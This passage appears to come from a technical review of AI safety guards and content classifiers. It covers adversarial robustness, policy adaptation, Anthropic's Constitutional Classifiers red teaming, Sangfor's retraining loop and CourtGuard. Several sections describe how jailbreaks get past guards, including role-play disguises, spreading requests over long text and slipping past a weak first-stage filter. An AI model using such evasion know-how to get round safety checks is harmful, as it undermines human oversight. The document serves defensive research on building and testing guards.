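Every value of ε leads to one of two errors. If ε is too small to include the scene from the play, training doesn't protect the guard against that scene. If ε is large enough to include the scene, it also includes the permitted question, which the guard then learns to flag.

A better measure of distance would solve this, but it would have to place every text closer to texts with the same correct label than to any text with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new text perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example.

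Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits. In one case, changing only 20 pixels made people read a 3 as a 5. They had forty people label the altered images, then checked how often classifiers agreed with those labels. On successful alterations that changed only a few pixels, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 80% of the time, while five classifiers built to be robust agreed 27% to 58% of the time.

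One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand within this limit. The proof is correct, but it assumes that an image's original label is still right after the change, which was false for most of these images.

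The problem is more serious when the policy can change, because the policy determines what counts as a disguise. Consider the health service, which forbids diagnoses, and a homework service for children that forbids role-play but allows health questions:

| Message | Health service | Homework service |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a diagnosis | Violating | Permitted |
| The same request as role-play | Violating | Violating |
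| Plain question about sleep | Permitted | Permitted |

The plain request belongs with the role-play version under the health service's policy, but with the question about sleep under the homework service's policy. No single measure of distance is therefore right for both policies, and a guard that has learned to ignore role-play suits the health service but not the homework service.

This follows from the definitions, but it doesn't make adaptation and robustness incompatible. Robustness, as defined earlier, only requires the guard to keep flagging versions of an input that still violate the current policy. The conflict comes from training the guard to ignore certain features under every policy. A guard could avoid it by using the current policy to determine which features matter.

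Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in text. Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One attack replaced words with synonyms, which should leave the answer the same. The other replaced a single word with its opposite, which should usually change it. An attack succeeded if the model's answer changed when it shouldn't have, or stayed the same when it should have changed. These are the results for BERT, an older language model:

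| Training | Accuracy on original text | Synonym attack success | Opposite-word attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Standard adversarial training (A2T) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Random synonyms throughout training (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Synonyms and opposites together | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made the model more likely to miss a reversal of meaning. With RoBERTa, a related model, the success rate of the opposite-word attack rose even more, from 55.9% to 67.2%. Accuracy on the original text hardly shows this damage, especially for BERT, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and synonym attacks would think SAFER improved the model with almost no drawback.

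The trade-off isn't inevitable. Standard adversarial training cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT by 15 points without making opposite-word attacks any more successful. Chen and colleagues' own method uses both kinds of change, bringing a sentence closer to its synonym version in the model's internal representation and pushing it away from its opposite-word version. Both attacks then succeeded less often than after normal training, although synonym attacks still succeeded more than twice as often as with SAFER.

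Some developers of policy-conditioned guards already train on both kinds of change, as Feng and colleagues did by varying the policies for AdaGuard. Song and colleagues call matched pairs of permitting and forbidding policies "essential for stable policy adaptation" in their image guard. Neither method includes disguised messages in the same way, but developers could add them by training the guard to give a disguised violation the same verdict as the plain one, and to give the opposite verdict to a permitted message that closely resembles it.

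Excess invariance is a real problem in guards. DynaGuard often kept reporting a violation after researchers had removed the violated rule. *LPG* also reports that when they removed the whole policy, DynaGuard's F1 fell from 56.6% to below 6%, because it called almost everything safe. DynaGuard therefore reacts strongly to whether there is a policy, and much less to which rules are in it. However, this experiment doesn't show that training against attacks caused the problem.

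Researchers have measured the trade-off in digit classifiers and in models that compare sentences, but not in guards. Chen and colleagues also tried detecting toxic comments, a task closer to moderation, but left it out of their results because adding toxic words fooled the models almost every time, leaving no trade-off to observe.

### Many boundaries in one model

A single guard has to handle many kinds of violation, and what it learns about one may interfere with another. An AI agent deleting someone's emails without permission, for example, has little in common with hate speech. If developers also want the guard to apply new policies and catch disguised violations, the same model has to do even more.

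*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called GuardZoo to study this interference. It combines 32,460 conversations from nine datasets under one list of 15 unsafe categories. Three language models labelled every conversation. They agreed fully on 20,133, and human annotators decided the rest. About a third of the unsafe conversations violate more than one category, so guards have to name every category that applies.

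Mo and colleagues propose RouteGuard, a system of several models, as a remedy. Five small guards, called experts, each cover one group of categories: agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct or social risks. Another model, the router, reads each conversation and sends it to one or more experts, or to none if it looks safe. The system then combines the experts' answers.

To measure the interference, Mo and colleagues compared each expert with a single model of the same size that covers all 15 categories. The figures are average F1 scores over the categories in each group:

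| Group | Expert, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Expert, 8B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4% | 80.6% | 93.6% | 83.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7% | 80.6% | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| Physical harm | 78.6% | 73.1% | 80.3% | 78.3% |
| Social risks | 70.7% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 74.2% |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5% | 82.6% | 83.3% | 82.8% |

Agent safety accounts for most of the difference. In the other four groups, the small experts lead by 2.3 points on average and the large ones by 0.6 points. Larger models therefore seem to handle several kinds of violation at once much better than small ones. Agent safety may be a special case because records of agents using tools differ greatly from ordinary conversations.

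The interference also makes more difference to classifying violations than to detecting them. With its smallest router, the complete RouteGuard system had an average F1 of 67.8% across the categories, compared with 62.7% for a single model with 0.6 billion parameters. But the single model was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation was unsafe, with an F1 of 89.8% against 88.7%, so an operator who only wants to block violations would gain little from RouteGuard. With the largest router, RouteGuard's lead over the best single model in average category F1 was less than half a point.

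RouteGuard's advantage was clearer on two datasets that Mo and colleagues had kept out of training. With the 4-billion-parameter router, its category F1, pooled over all categories, was 53.1%, compared with 46.4% for the best single model. The categories were the same as before, so this is evidence about how RouteGuard performs on unfamiliar sources but doesn't show whether it can adapt to new rules.

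To cover a new kind of risk, developers train another expert and leave the existing ones unchanged. They also update the router, using 20% of the data from all groups. In Mo and colleagues' tests, this preserved the system's performance across categories better than training one model on each new group in turn. It is a practical way to extend a guard, but it isn't zero-shot adaptation. The new expert needs labelled examples, so the health service couldn't write a rule and enforce it this way on the same day.

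Mo and colleagues give no separate results for disguised messages, so the benefit against them is unknown. The router could itself be a weak point, because if it classifies a disguised request as safe, no expert will check the request.

Interference has thus been measured, at least in small models with fixed categories. The finding applies less directly to policy-conditioned guards, which read the boundary from the policy and don't have to store one for every possible rule. But Shieldstral lost 1.4 points on Aegis v2 after training for new categories, which suggests that interference can still affect them. GuardZoo doesn't show whether robustness to attacks competes for the same capacity.

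### How an editable policy could help

Adaptation may also make a guard more robust. Suppose users discover that the health service's guard misses requests for a diagnosis when they appear in fiction. The operator of a policy-conditioned guard can add a sentence to the policy the same day saying that such requests are violations in fiction too, whereas users can exploit the gap in a fixed-taxonomy guard until someone retrains it.

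Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this argument in *RSafe*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter guard to reason about a list of safety categories before giving its verdict. They used about 10,000 public examples and 18 categories, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Users can replace the categories without retraining the guard.

Zheng and colleagues then tested the guard on WildGuardTest, a dataset they had kept out of training, which contains both plain and adversarial prompts. They ran the guard once with its usual categories and once with the test set's categories. The table also includes two guards with their own fixed categories.

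| Guard | F1, plain prompts | F1, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 59.5% | 31.4% |
| Llama Guard (8B) | 87.2% | 60.9% |
| RSafe with its usual categories | 84.5% | 66.8% |
| RSafe with the test set's categories | 89.9% | 71.7% |

Changing the categories improved results on both kinds of prompt by about five points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that tailoring the policy makes the guard more robust, including against adversarial prompts. This counts against a simple conflict between the two aims, because the guard was more accurate on adversarial prompts when its policy fitted the test.

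But the gap between plain and adversarial prompts didn't shrink. It was 17.7 points with the usual categories and 18.2 with the test set's categories. The new categories seem to have clarified what the guard should flag without reducing the effect of disguising a prompt.

The improvement on adversarial prompts also came with false alarms that the F1 score alone doesn't show. The published accuracy and F1 figures together imply that, for every 100 adversarial prompts, the guard caught about four more violations but also flagged about three more permitted prompts. For every 100 plain prompts, it caught about four more violations with hardly any additional false alarms. With the new categories, the guard may have become more likely to flag adversarial prompts in general, including harmless ones.

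This experiment doesn't settle the equal-cost claim. RSafe's training categories came from widely used benchmarks, so the test set's categories were probably familiar in substance, even if their names and boundaries differed. The adversarial prompts were a fixed set that nobody adapted to the guard or the new categories. Zheng and colleagues also didn't write a rule in response to a particular attack, as an operator would.

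An operator who relies on quick edits must also notice the attack and describe it well. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guard can't make full use of a custom policy if users can't identify or express what it should cover. Wording that is too narrow can miss the next disguised attack, while wording that is too broad could block a user who is writing a play about a doctor and doesn't want a diagnosis.

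## Hardening, retraining and layering guards

Besides editing the policy, developers can respond to an attack by attaching a small trained component to the guard, retraining the guard on new examples, or running several guards in sequence. These methods can make a guard much harder to fool, but some delay new rules or prevent the operator from adding any without the developer's help.

### Correcting a guard from the inside

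Lv and colleagues built Gamma-Guard as an add-on for existing guards. It corrects the intermediate values a guard computes before giving a verdict, without changing the guard's parameters.

Lv and colleagues first compared how Llama Guard processes plain and attacked text. The guard turns every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through 32 layers. The attacks had already shifted the embeddings, but the guard's leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe" was the same for both kinds of text until the last five layers. They concluded that it is best to intervene right after the embeddings. However, even a harmless change of wording shifts the embeddings, so the comparison doesn't prove that the errors begin there.

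The add-on replaces each embedding x with

x̃ = x + γΔ(x)

Here Δ(x) is a correction that a small two-layer network computes, and γ is a learned number that scales it. For example, if one of the numbers in x is 0.8 and the network's correction to it is −0.5, the result is 0.8 when γ is 0 and 0.5 when γ is 0.6.

Training starts with γ at or near zero, so the guard initially behaves as it did before. γ multiplies the updates to the network's output layer, so they stay small until γ has grown. This prevents an untrained correction from disrupting a working guard.

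Gamma-Guard also adjusts attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. It adds a learned value between −1 and 1 to the raw attention scores before the model turns them into weights. Because that step uses exponentials, the adjustment can change the ratio between two tokens' weights by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, which can weaken a distracting token but not remove it. A filter in the first few layers also removes rapid fluctuations from one token to the next, on the assumption that these come from attacks rather than ordinary meaning.

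The add-on provides most of its protection without the attention adjustment, but the adjustment improves it considerably. On five attacks, Llama Guard 3 was right at most 18% of the time without the add-on, 58% to 72% with the add-on but no adjustment, and 94% to 98% with the adjustment in every fifth layer. Lv and colleagues report no such comparison for the filter.

The add-on was trained on only 600 items from three public datasets. Half were unaltered, and half had been modified by attacks that add text, substitute words or rewrite sentences. The add-on increases the number of parameters by less than 0.1% and the response time by about 2%.

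### What the Gamma-Guard results show

Lv and colleagues tested 12 attack methods on each dataset, with 100 items per method. These are the results for Llama Guard 3, with the attacked columns averaged over the 12 methods:

| Dataset | Attacked, without add-on | Attacked, with add-on | Unaltered, without add-on | Unaltered, with add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 100% | 92% |
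| XSTest | 2% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 100% | 92% |

On BeaverTails, accuracy on individual attacks ranged from 0% to 18% without the add-on and from 86% to 100% with it. The add-on requires little training and computation.

The gain was smaller on AdvBench. For two methods that rewrite whole sentences, accuracy was 73% and 66% there, compared with 96% and 92% on BeaverTails. Lv and colleagues identify rewriting as the main remaining weakness. This would matter to the health service, whose users might rewrite a request as a scene from a play.

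The scores on unaltered items can't show whether the add-on corrects any of Llama Guard 3's mistakes. Lv and colleagues kept a label only if Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check all agreed, so the test excluded every item Llama Guard 3 got wrong. The guard therefore scored 100% on the unaltered items, and the add-on could only lower that score.

The drop from 100% to 92% is also ambiguous because accuracy combines missed violations with false alarms on permitted items. If the entire drop came from false alarms, an operator with mostly harmless traffic would probably find the add-on unusable.

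The training and test items come from the same three datasets and cover the same broad types of attack. Lv and colleagues do not report keeping a dataset or an attack type out of training, or testing an adaptive attack designed against the guard with the add-on in place. An attacker who could query the hardened guard might start from the AdvBench results to look for rewrites that the correction doesn't handle.

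They did not test new policies either. The correction applies to every token in the guard's input, and Llama Guard's input contains the policy as well as the message. A network trained under the usual categories might therefore treat an unusual new rule as noise. The training also pulls the hardened guard's answers towards those of the original guard, and does not teach it to change a verdict when the policy changes. It is unknown whether the add-on makes the guard less responsive to its policy, but flip pairs would be an easy way to test this.

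### Turning written rules into training data

Anthropic's classifiers also start from written rules, but the developers use these rules to create training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call the rules a constitution. It lists both restricted content, such as how to obtain controlled chemicals, and permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry. The data comes from several steps:

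1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category.
2. The developers translate and paraphrase these texts or disguise them with known types of jailbreak, keeping the labels.
3. A language model generates further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless texts to limit false alarms.

This process partly answers the objection that developers have no attacks on a new rule to train with. Once they add a rule to the constitution, they can disguise its examples in the same ways as the others, so the classifier trains on disguised violations before any real attacker tries to get around the rule. Training on more kinds of disguise generally made the classifiers more robust, though they can still miss a disguise that nobody thought of.

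Anthropic tested a prototype by paying people to try to break it, a practice called red teaming. It invited 405 people and estimates that 183 actively took part, spending about 4,700 hours in total. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the methods in their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

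However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A classifier this strict is bound to stop many attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable version would resist them.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with more categories of permitted content, a smaller underlying model and a new constitution covering only chemical weapons. In automated tests, the protected system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, including those using types of disguise kept out of training, while the main model alone blocked 14%. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Red teamers did not target this version, so its robustness to adaptive attacks was less certain than the prototype's.

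The scope of the rules also affected the false-positive rate. With the same improved method but the original, broader constitution, the rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. An operator who adds rules to a classifier should therefore expect more false alarms, even with the same training method.

Sharma and colleagues also tested three classifiers that were given instructions but no special training. All three used a larger model than the trained classifiers, yet they let more attacks through, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run. This is evidence that training is worthwhile when a rule is stable and the stakes are high. But the comparison is from early 2025, and the instructed model had not been trained to apply written policies. Newer policy-conditioned guards might come closer to the trained classifiers' performance.

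The new constitution shows that the method can cover different rules without hand-collected examples. But the rules take effect only after the developer generates new data and trains again, so the health service couldn't change the verdict on the next message just by adding its rule to the text.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the 2025 design by spreading a request across a longer text or by having the main model disguise its answer. Anthropic responded with the single classifier described earlier, which reads the request and the answer together.

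*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Compute figures are relative to the earlier design, which used separate classifiers for requests and answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on live traffic | Relative cost |
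|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single classifier for the exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Internal detector, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic recommends the last system for production. It uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier and refuses far less often than the 2025 prototype. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

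The table doesn't prove that the last system is the most robust. If it had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence for reading the whole exchange is stronger. The three systems that do this had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers.

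Red teaming can also miss attacks that more skilled people would find. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table. Experts outside the programme did, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Anyone reporting that no attack succeeded should therefore also give the number of attempts and describe who made them.

The gain in efficiency makes the system more specialised, because its internal detector reads the activity of one main model and another model would need its own detector. The red-teaming questions also covered only weapons capable of mass harm. The results are good evidence that a developer can protect a few fixed rules with little extra compute, but they don't show that house rules would get the same protection.

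### Retraining every time something gets through

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster form of retraining. The Chinese company Sangfor Technologies has used it since April 2026 to update a 1.7-billion-parameter guard that screens its customers' traffic. The system handles new kinds of disguise as well as new categories of harm, such as help with gambling.

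Each round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm that a threat is getting past the guard. They write a description of the threat and provide at least 30 examples. Software agents built on language models then

1. generate about 4,000 training items, half violating and half permitted
2. check the labels and the range of cases covered
3. reduce the set, keeping every item that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about
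4. retrain the guard and decide whether it is ready for release.

All the permitted items for a new category are closely related to the forbidden subject. The gambling data, for instance, includes both betting advice and text that discourages gambling, so a guard that flagged every mention of gambling would misclassify half of it.

Each round retrains the original language model on all the data kept so far. Continuing from the latest guard would take less compute, but the guard could lose old skills and keep the effects of a bad round. Restarting from the original model also lets Sangfor discard a version that turns out badly.

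The system releases a new version of the guard only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If F1 on the new threat is below 90%, the system generates new data. In cases between these limits, it tries to repair the guard with reinforcement learning. After two failures, a person takes over.

The paper follows six rounds. All figures are F1 scores, and the items come mostly from real traffic.

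| Threat | Before the first round | After the round for this threat | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese wording | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| False territorial claims | 21.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

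The original guard already had a fairly high F1 on role-play, but only because it flagged most of it. It caught 97.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 66.9% of permitted items. After the role-play round of retraining, it caught 97.7% of violations and wrongly flagged only 1.7% of permitted items. It had learned to tell harmful role-play from harmless. The health service would also need a guard that can do this.

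The guard kept what it had learned in earlier rounds, and none of the six scores later fell by more than 1.5 points. However, the release check compares each version only with the one before, so a score could fall by four points in every round and the guard would still pass each time. A fixed minimum score for every earlier threat would prevent this.

The tests cover new categories in plain form and disguised content, but no test set was designed to combine the two, such as gambling help hidden in role-play. That combination is the most important case here, and it is unclear whether training on the gambling category and the role-play disguise separately is enough to stop it.

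ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN-Guard* applies a similar idea to Qwen3Guard. An automated attacker keeps developing new ways to disguise harmful prompts, and the guard trains on those that got through, along with harmless prompts disguised in similar ways. Its average recall on 12 benchmarks is 91.6%, compared with 85.9% for the original guard. It also flagged nothing in 11 harmless benchmarks, but these mostly contain school questions, general knowledge and news, which the other guards almost never flagged either. The guard outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", and its documented input has no place for a policy, so this training doesn't help an operator enforce a new rule.

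### How long a new rule stays uncovered

A typical round at Sangfor takes about 16 hours: 2 for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the evidence, 5 to generate data, 3 to check it and 6 to train. The reinforcement learning stage adds 8 hours. The same work used to take 40 to 90 hours per threat. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data.

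These times do not include the wait before the round begins. Someone has to notice the threat and collect at least 30 examples, and the new version still has to pass a release review. For a new rule, the total delay is therefore

time to notice + time to collect examples + time to retrain + time to release

Suppose 100 people a day ask the health service for a diagnosis, and its fixed-taxonomy guard lets all of them through. If staff review 5% of messages at random, they find about five examples a day and need six days to collect 30. Retraining takes roughly another day, so about 700 requests get through before the rule takes effect. A policy-conditioned guard with 80% recall would let through 140 in the same week.

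Staff could also write the 30 examples themselves and save most of that week. But they would have to guess how users phrase such requests, and the guard might learn the staff's style more than the users'.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Uber designed a guard to keep customer-facing AI agents to their intended tasks. They found that a classifier trained for particular agents worked well on those agents but got worse when the rules changed and had to be retrained. They chose instead a general language model that reads a written description of what each agent may do. They rate the designs only as low, medium or high, so it isn't clear how much accuracy the trained classifier lost.

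Their tests also show that editing the text can improve detection. The guard caught 57.3% of requests outside an agent's job when given a general description of the agent, and 83.3% when given a list of permitted tasks. After the engineers reviewed the guard's mistakes and clarified the list, it caught 93.5%. The share of legitimate messages it wrongly blocked stayed at about 3.7%. Some of the final gain may come from fitting the list to the benchmark, although Pal and colleagues also ran a check on held-out data.

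The same guard caught at least 96.8% of adversarial messages once it had a list of permitted tasks. Adding the list made it better at recognising what was outside an agent's job. But the test can't show whether the guard would withstand a determined attacker, because most of the messages came from fixed templates and nobody adapted them to the guard.

Operators can combine the two approaches. The health service could put its rule into a policy-conditioned guard on the first day and accept some mistakes. Staff could then check the messages the guard flags and use them to train a more robust classifier. They would also need to check messages the guard passed, because otherwise the training data would leave out the violations it missed.

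### What a fast filter never passes on

Checking every message against a long policy takes a lot of compute, so some developers filter messages with a smaller classifier first. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select relevant content, which its internal guard then reviews by reasoning from a written policy. OpenAI tunes the classifiers for high recall because a false alarm only leads to an extra review, while a missed violation is never reviewed.

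Call the fast classifier the filter and the policy-based guard the reviewer. If the system blocks only what both of them flag, then

recall of the system = recall of the filter × recall of the reviewer

The reviewer's recall here is measured only on the violations that the filter sends it. The false-positive rates multiply in the same way, which is the main advantage of this design. Suppose the health service grows to 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 ask for a diagnosis. The filter sends on 95% of the violating messages and 10% of the permitted ones. The reviewer then flags 90% of the violating messages it receives and 5% of the permitted ones.

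| | Violating | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Sent on by the filter | 950 | 9,900 |
| Flagged by the reviewer | 855 | 495 |

The system's recall is 85.5% and its false-positive rate is 0.5%. The reviewer reads only 10,850 messages, about 11% of the total. But even a perfect reviewer couldn't raise recall above 95%, because 50 violations never reach it.

A new rule can make this limit much lower. The figures above assume that the filter already recognises requests for a diagnosis. If it was trained for other subjects, it might pass on only 300 of the 1,000. The reviewer would flag 270 of these, so the system's recall would be 27%. Better policy wording for the reviewer could not raise recall above 30%, because the other 700 requests would never reach it.

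Disguised messages cause the same problem. If role-play lowers the filter's recall from 95% to 60%, the system catches at most 60% of these violations, however well the reviewer detects them. As with RouteGuard's router, an attacker only has to evade the filter, which is usually the smaller and weaker model.

How much this limits an operator depends on what the filter detects. OpenAI's filters detect subjects rather than violations. Since content about biology already goes to the reviewer, a new rule about biology can take effect as soon as someone adds it to the reviewer's policy. A rule about shop discounts would require a different filter, or running the reviewer without one. Anthropic trains its filter to recognise harmful exchanges directly, so a rule against something the filter was trained to treat as harmless would probably require retraining it.

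Two stages can still be more robust than one if they make different mistakes. In Anthropic's production system, a detector that monitors the model's internal activity sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the detector at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. On a fixed set of about 7,000 attack conversations, this kind of combination worked better than either part alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the weights for this comparison were chosen on the test set, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The classifier can also only help with harmful exchanges that the detector sends to it.

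An operator can find what the filter misses by sending the reviewer a random sample of the messages the filter passes. In the example with the new rule, the filter passes 89,800 messages a day without review. A 1% sample would contain about 900 messages, including 7 requests for a diagnosis, and the reviewer would probably flag 6 of those. It might also wrongly flag up to 45 permitted messages, so a person would have to check the results. But within a few days, the operator would see that the filter doesn't cover the new rule.

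Adding stages also adds software that can fail. During Anthropic's 2025 red teaming, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the content, but a bug let through up to 128 more tokens of the answer. Anthropic therefore recommends testing the whole system, because the connections between its parts can fail even when each classifier works.

For a service with moderate traffic, it may be simpler to run the policy-conditioned guard on every message. Uber's engineers considered adding a filter to settle clear cases by comparing messages with stored examples, but decided that maintaining it alongside the guard would be too complicated. Their language model checks each request and each final answer, adding a median delay of 95 milliseconds per check. They rejected a larger version that let fewer attacks through because it took 150 milliseconds and blocked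 slightly more legitimate requests.

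## Testing a guard for both before deployment

An operator who has chosen and hardened a guard still has to test whether it catches disguised violations of a new rule. Published results rarely show this, even for guards whose developers claim both adaptability and robustness. For example, CourtGuard, published in February 2026, reports high detection rates on attacks and successful adaptation to new policies, but mostly from separate tests.

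### What CourtGuard's results cover

CourtGuard judges a chatbot's replies by having language models debate them. It needs no training of its own, and the operator is meant to change the rules by loading different documents. As *CourtGuard* describes it, the process has four steps:

1. The software cuts the policy documents into overlapping passages of about 1,000 characters and finds the three closest in meaning to the user's request and the chatbot's reply.
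2. One language model argues that the reply breaks the policy or could cause harm, and another defends the reply. Both see the retrieved passages.
3. In a second round, each responds to the other's arguments.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores the reply from 1 to 3 for its conflict with the policy and from 1 to 3 for its practical danger.

A total of 2 or 3 means "safe", 4 means "borderline", and 5 or 6 means "unsafe".

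This scoring could be a problem for house rules. Suppose the health service's chatbot tells a user that a rash is probably shingles. The reply clearly breaks the rule against diagnoses, so it gets a 3 for the policy, but it is hardly dangerous, so it gets a 1 for practical harm. The total of 4 makes the verdict only "borderline".

On eight safety benchmarks, the best version of CourtGuard had an average accuracy of 87% and an average F1 of 86%. WildGuard, which has fixed categories, had 86% and 84%. Over all 1,785 items, CourtGuard wrongly flagged fewer permitted items than WildGuard (15.0% versus 19.6%) but also caught fewer violations (86.2% versus 88.2%). An operator who mainly fears missed violations might prefer WildGuard, which also doesn't need the five model runs that CourtGuard uses to judge one reply.

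The developers used 850 chat model replies for the attack test, mostly to adversarial requests. Three people labelled the replies under the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, and found 345 violations.

| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard (one round of debate) | 95.7% | 10.9% |
| WildGuard | 94.2% | 15.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 90.1% | 6.9% |

CourtGuard caught 330 of the 345 violations and WildGuard caught 325, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The attacks are also less varied than the nine sources of replies suggest, because one source consists of ordinary instructions and has no violations, and the published counts imply that another contributed only about four violations.

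A bigger limitation is that all the attacks targeted the chat models, trying to make them answer harmful requests. CourtGuard then had to recognise the harmful answers. Nobody adjusted an attack to get past CourtGuard itself, and the policy was one it normally uses.

To test adaptation, CourtGuard's developers replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's vandalism policy and had it classify 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly. With so few edits, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 83% to 94%. CourtGuard's debate doesn't seem to have been necessary, since gpt-oss-safeguard also scored 90% with the policy in its prompt. The general model gpt-oss-20b scored 86%, which is within the same interval.

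The developers also changed much more than the policy. They rewrote the prompts for Wikipedia, retrieved ten passages instead of three, cut the debate to one round and replaced the two scores with a yes/no verdict. The new prompts describe typical bad edits, such as random typing and personal opinions. An operator with its own policy might have to do similar work to get similar accuracy. Also, nobody had altered the Wikipedia edits to evade the guard.

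Only one of the tests may have combined disguised content with a new policy. The developers gave CourtGuard articles from EU data protection and copyright law and took 50 cases from JailJudge, a jailbreak benchmark. A legal expert reviewed 33 of them and agreed with CourtGuard on 31, though seeing its reasoning along with its verdicts could have made agreement more likely. Some of the cases probably came from successful attacks, but *CourtGuard* gives no separate result for those, so there is no figure for how often the guard misses a disguised violation under a new policy.

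### Tests that combine more

*CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark from the company White Circle, combines a guard's accuracy and speed into one score. It runs guards on harmful requests, disguised versions of those requests and harmless requests, and measures their response times. The score is the product of the guard's F1 results, reduced for errors and slow responses. A guard with perfect accuracy gets only 0.7 if it exceeds the time limit.

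Combining a guard's results into a single score makes guards easy to rank but hides their weaknesses. If a guard has an F1 of 0.90 on plain requests and 0.60 on disguised ones, multiplying the two gives 0.54, the same as for a guard with about 0.73 on both. The first guard could be a poor choice for a service whose users try hard to get around its rules.

CircleGuardBench uses 17 fixed categories and describes no test in which the policy changes. Some categories would not suit every operator. One covers creative writing about crime, so a guard that correctly followed a crime fiction publisher's policy of allowing it would lose points. Another covers attempts to bypass an AI system's safeguards, so a guard can get credit for detecting the attempt without recognising the harmful request hidden in it. White Circle ranks its own two guards on the benchmark and reports that they outperform several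 competitors, so an independent test would be more convincing.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to testing the combination an operator needs. It tested guards that read a written policy and check each action an AI agent proposes. For example, a rule might forbid transfers above $500. The agent is allowed to use the transfer tool, so the guard can find a violation only by comparing the amount with the rule. A language model wrote requests intended to produce violations, along with harmless requests for comparison.

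The main test has 1,070 episodes, half of them with violations, in scenarios that were not used to generate training data. An attack succeeds if at least one violating action goes ahead. The attack success rate includes every episode with a violation, because the episodes have no earlier plain versions that a guard could have missed.

| Guard | Attack success rate | Permitted episodes blocked | Violating actions flagged | Permitted actions flagged |
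|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% | 2.8% | 66.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% | 91.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% | 3.6% | 96.7% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2% | 7.5% | 96.8% | 5.3% |

Training appears to have more than halved the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-14B, but the last two columns suggest that it did so mainly by making the guard choose "block" more often. The guard chooses one of five levels, from "pass" to "block". The top three levels count as flags, but only "block" stops the action. Before training, the guard already flagged 96.7% of violating actions, almost exactly as many as afterwards. Choosing "block" more often would also explain why the trained guard stopped twice as many permitted episodes. An operator who treated every flag as a block would probably see much less difference between the two versions.

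The test used the same ten kinds of rule as training, such as amount limits and restricted records. The results are therefore good evidence that guards can apply familiar kinds of rule to new situations, but they don't show how guards handle new kinds. Shang and colleagues also gave every guard the same fixed requests, with no plain versions for comparison, so there is no way to calculate how many violations a guard missed because of the attacker's wording.

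### Choosing policies and messages

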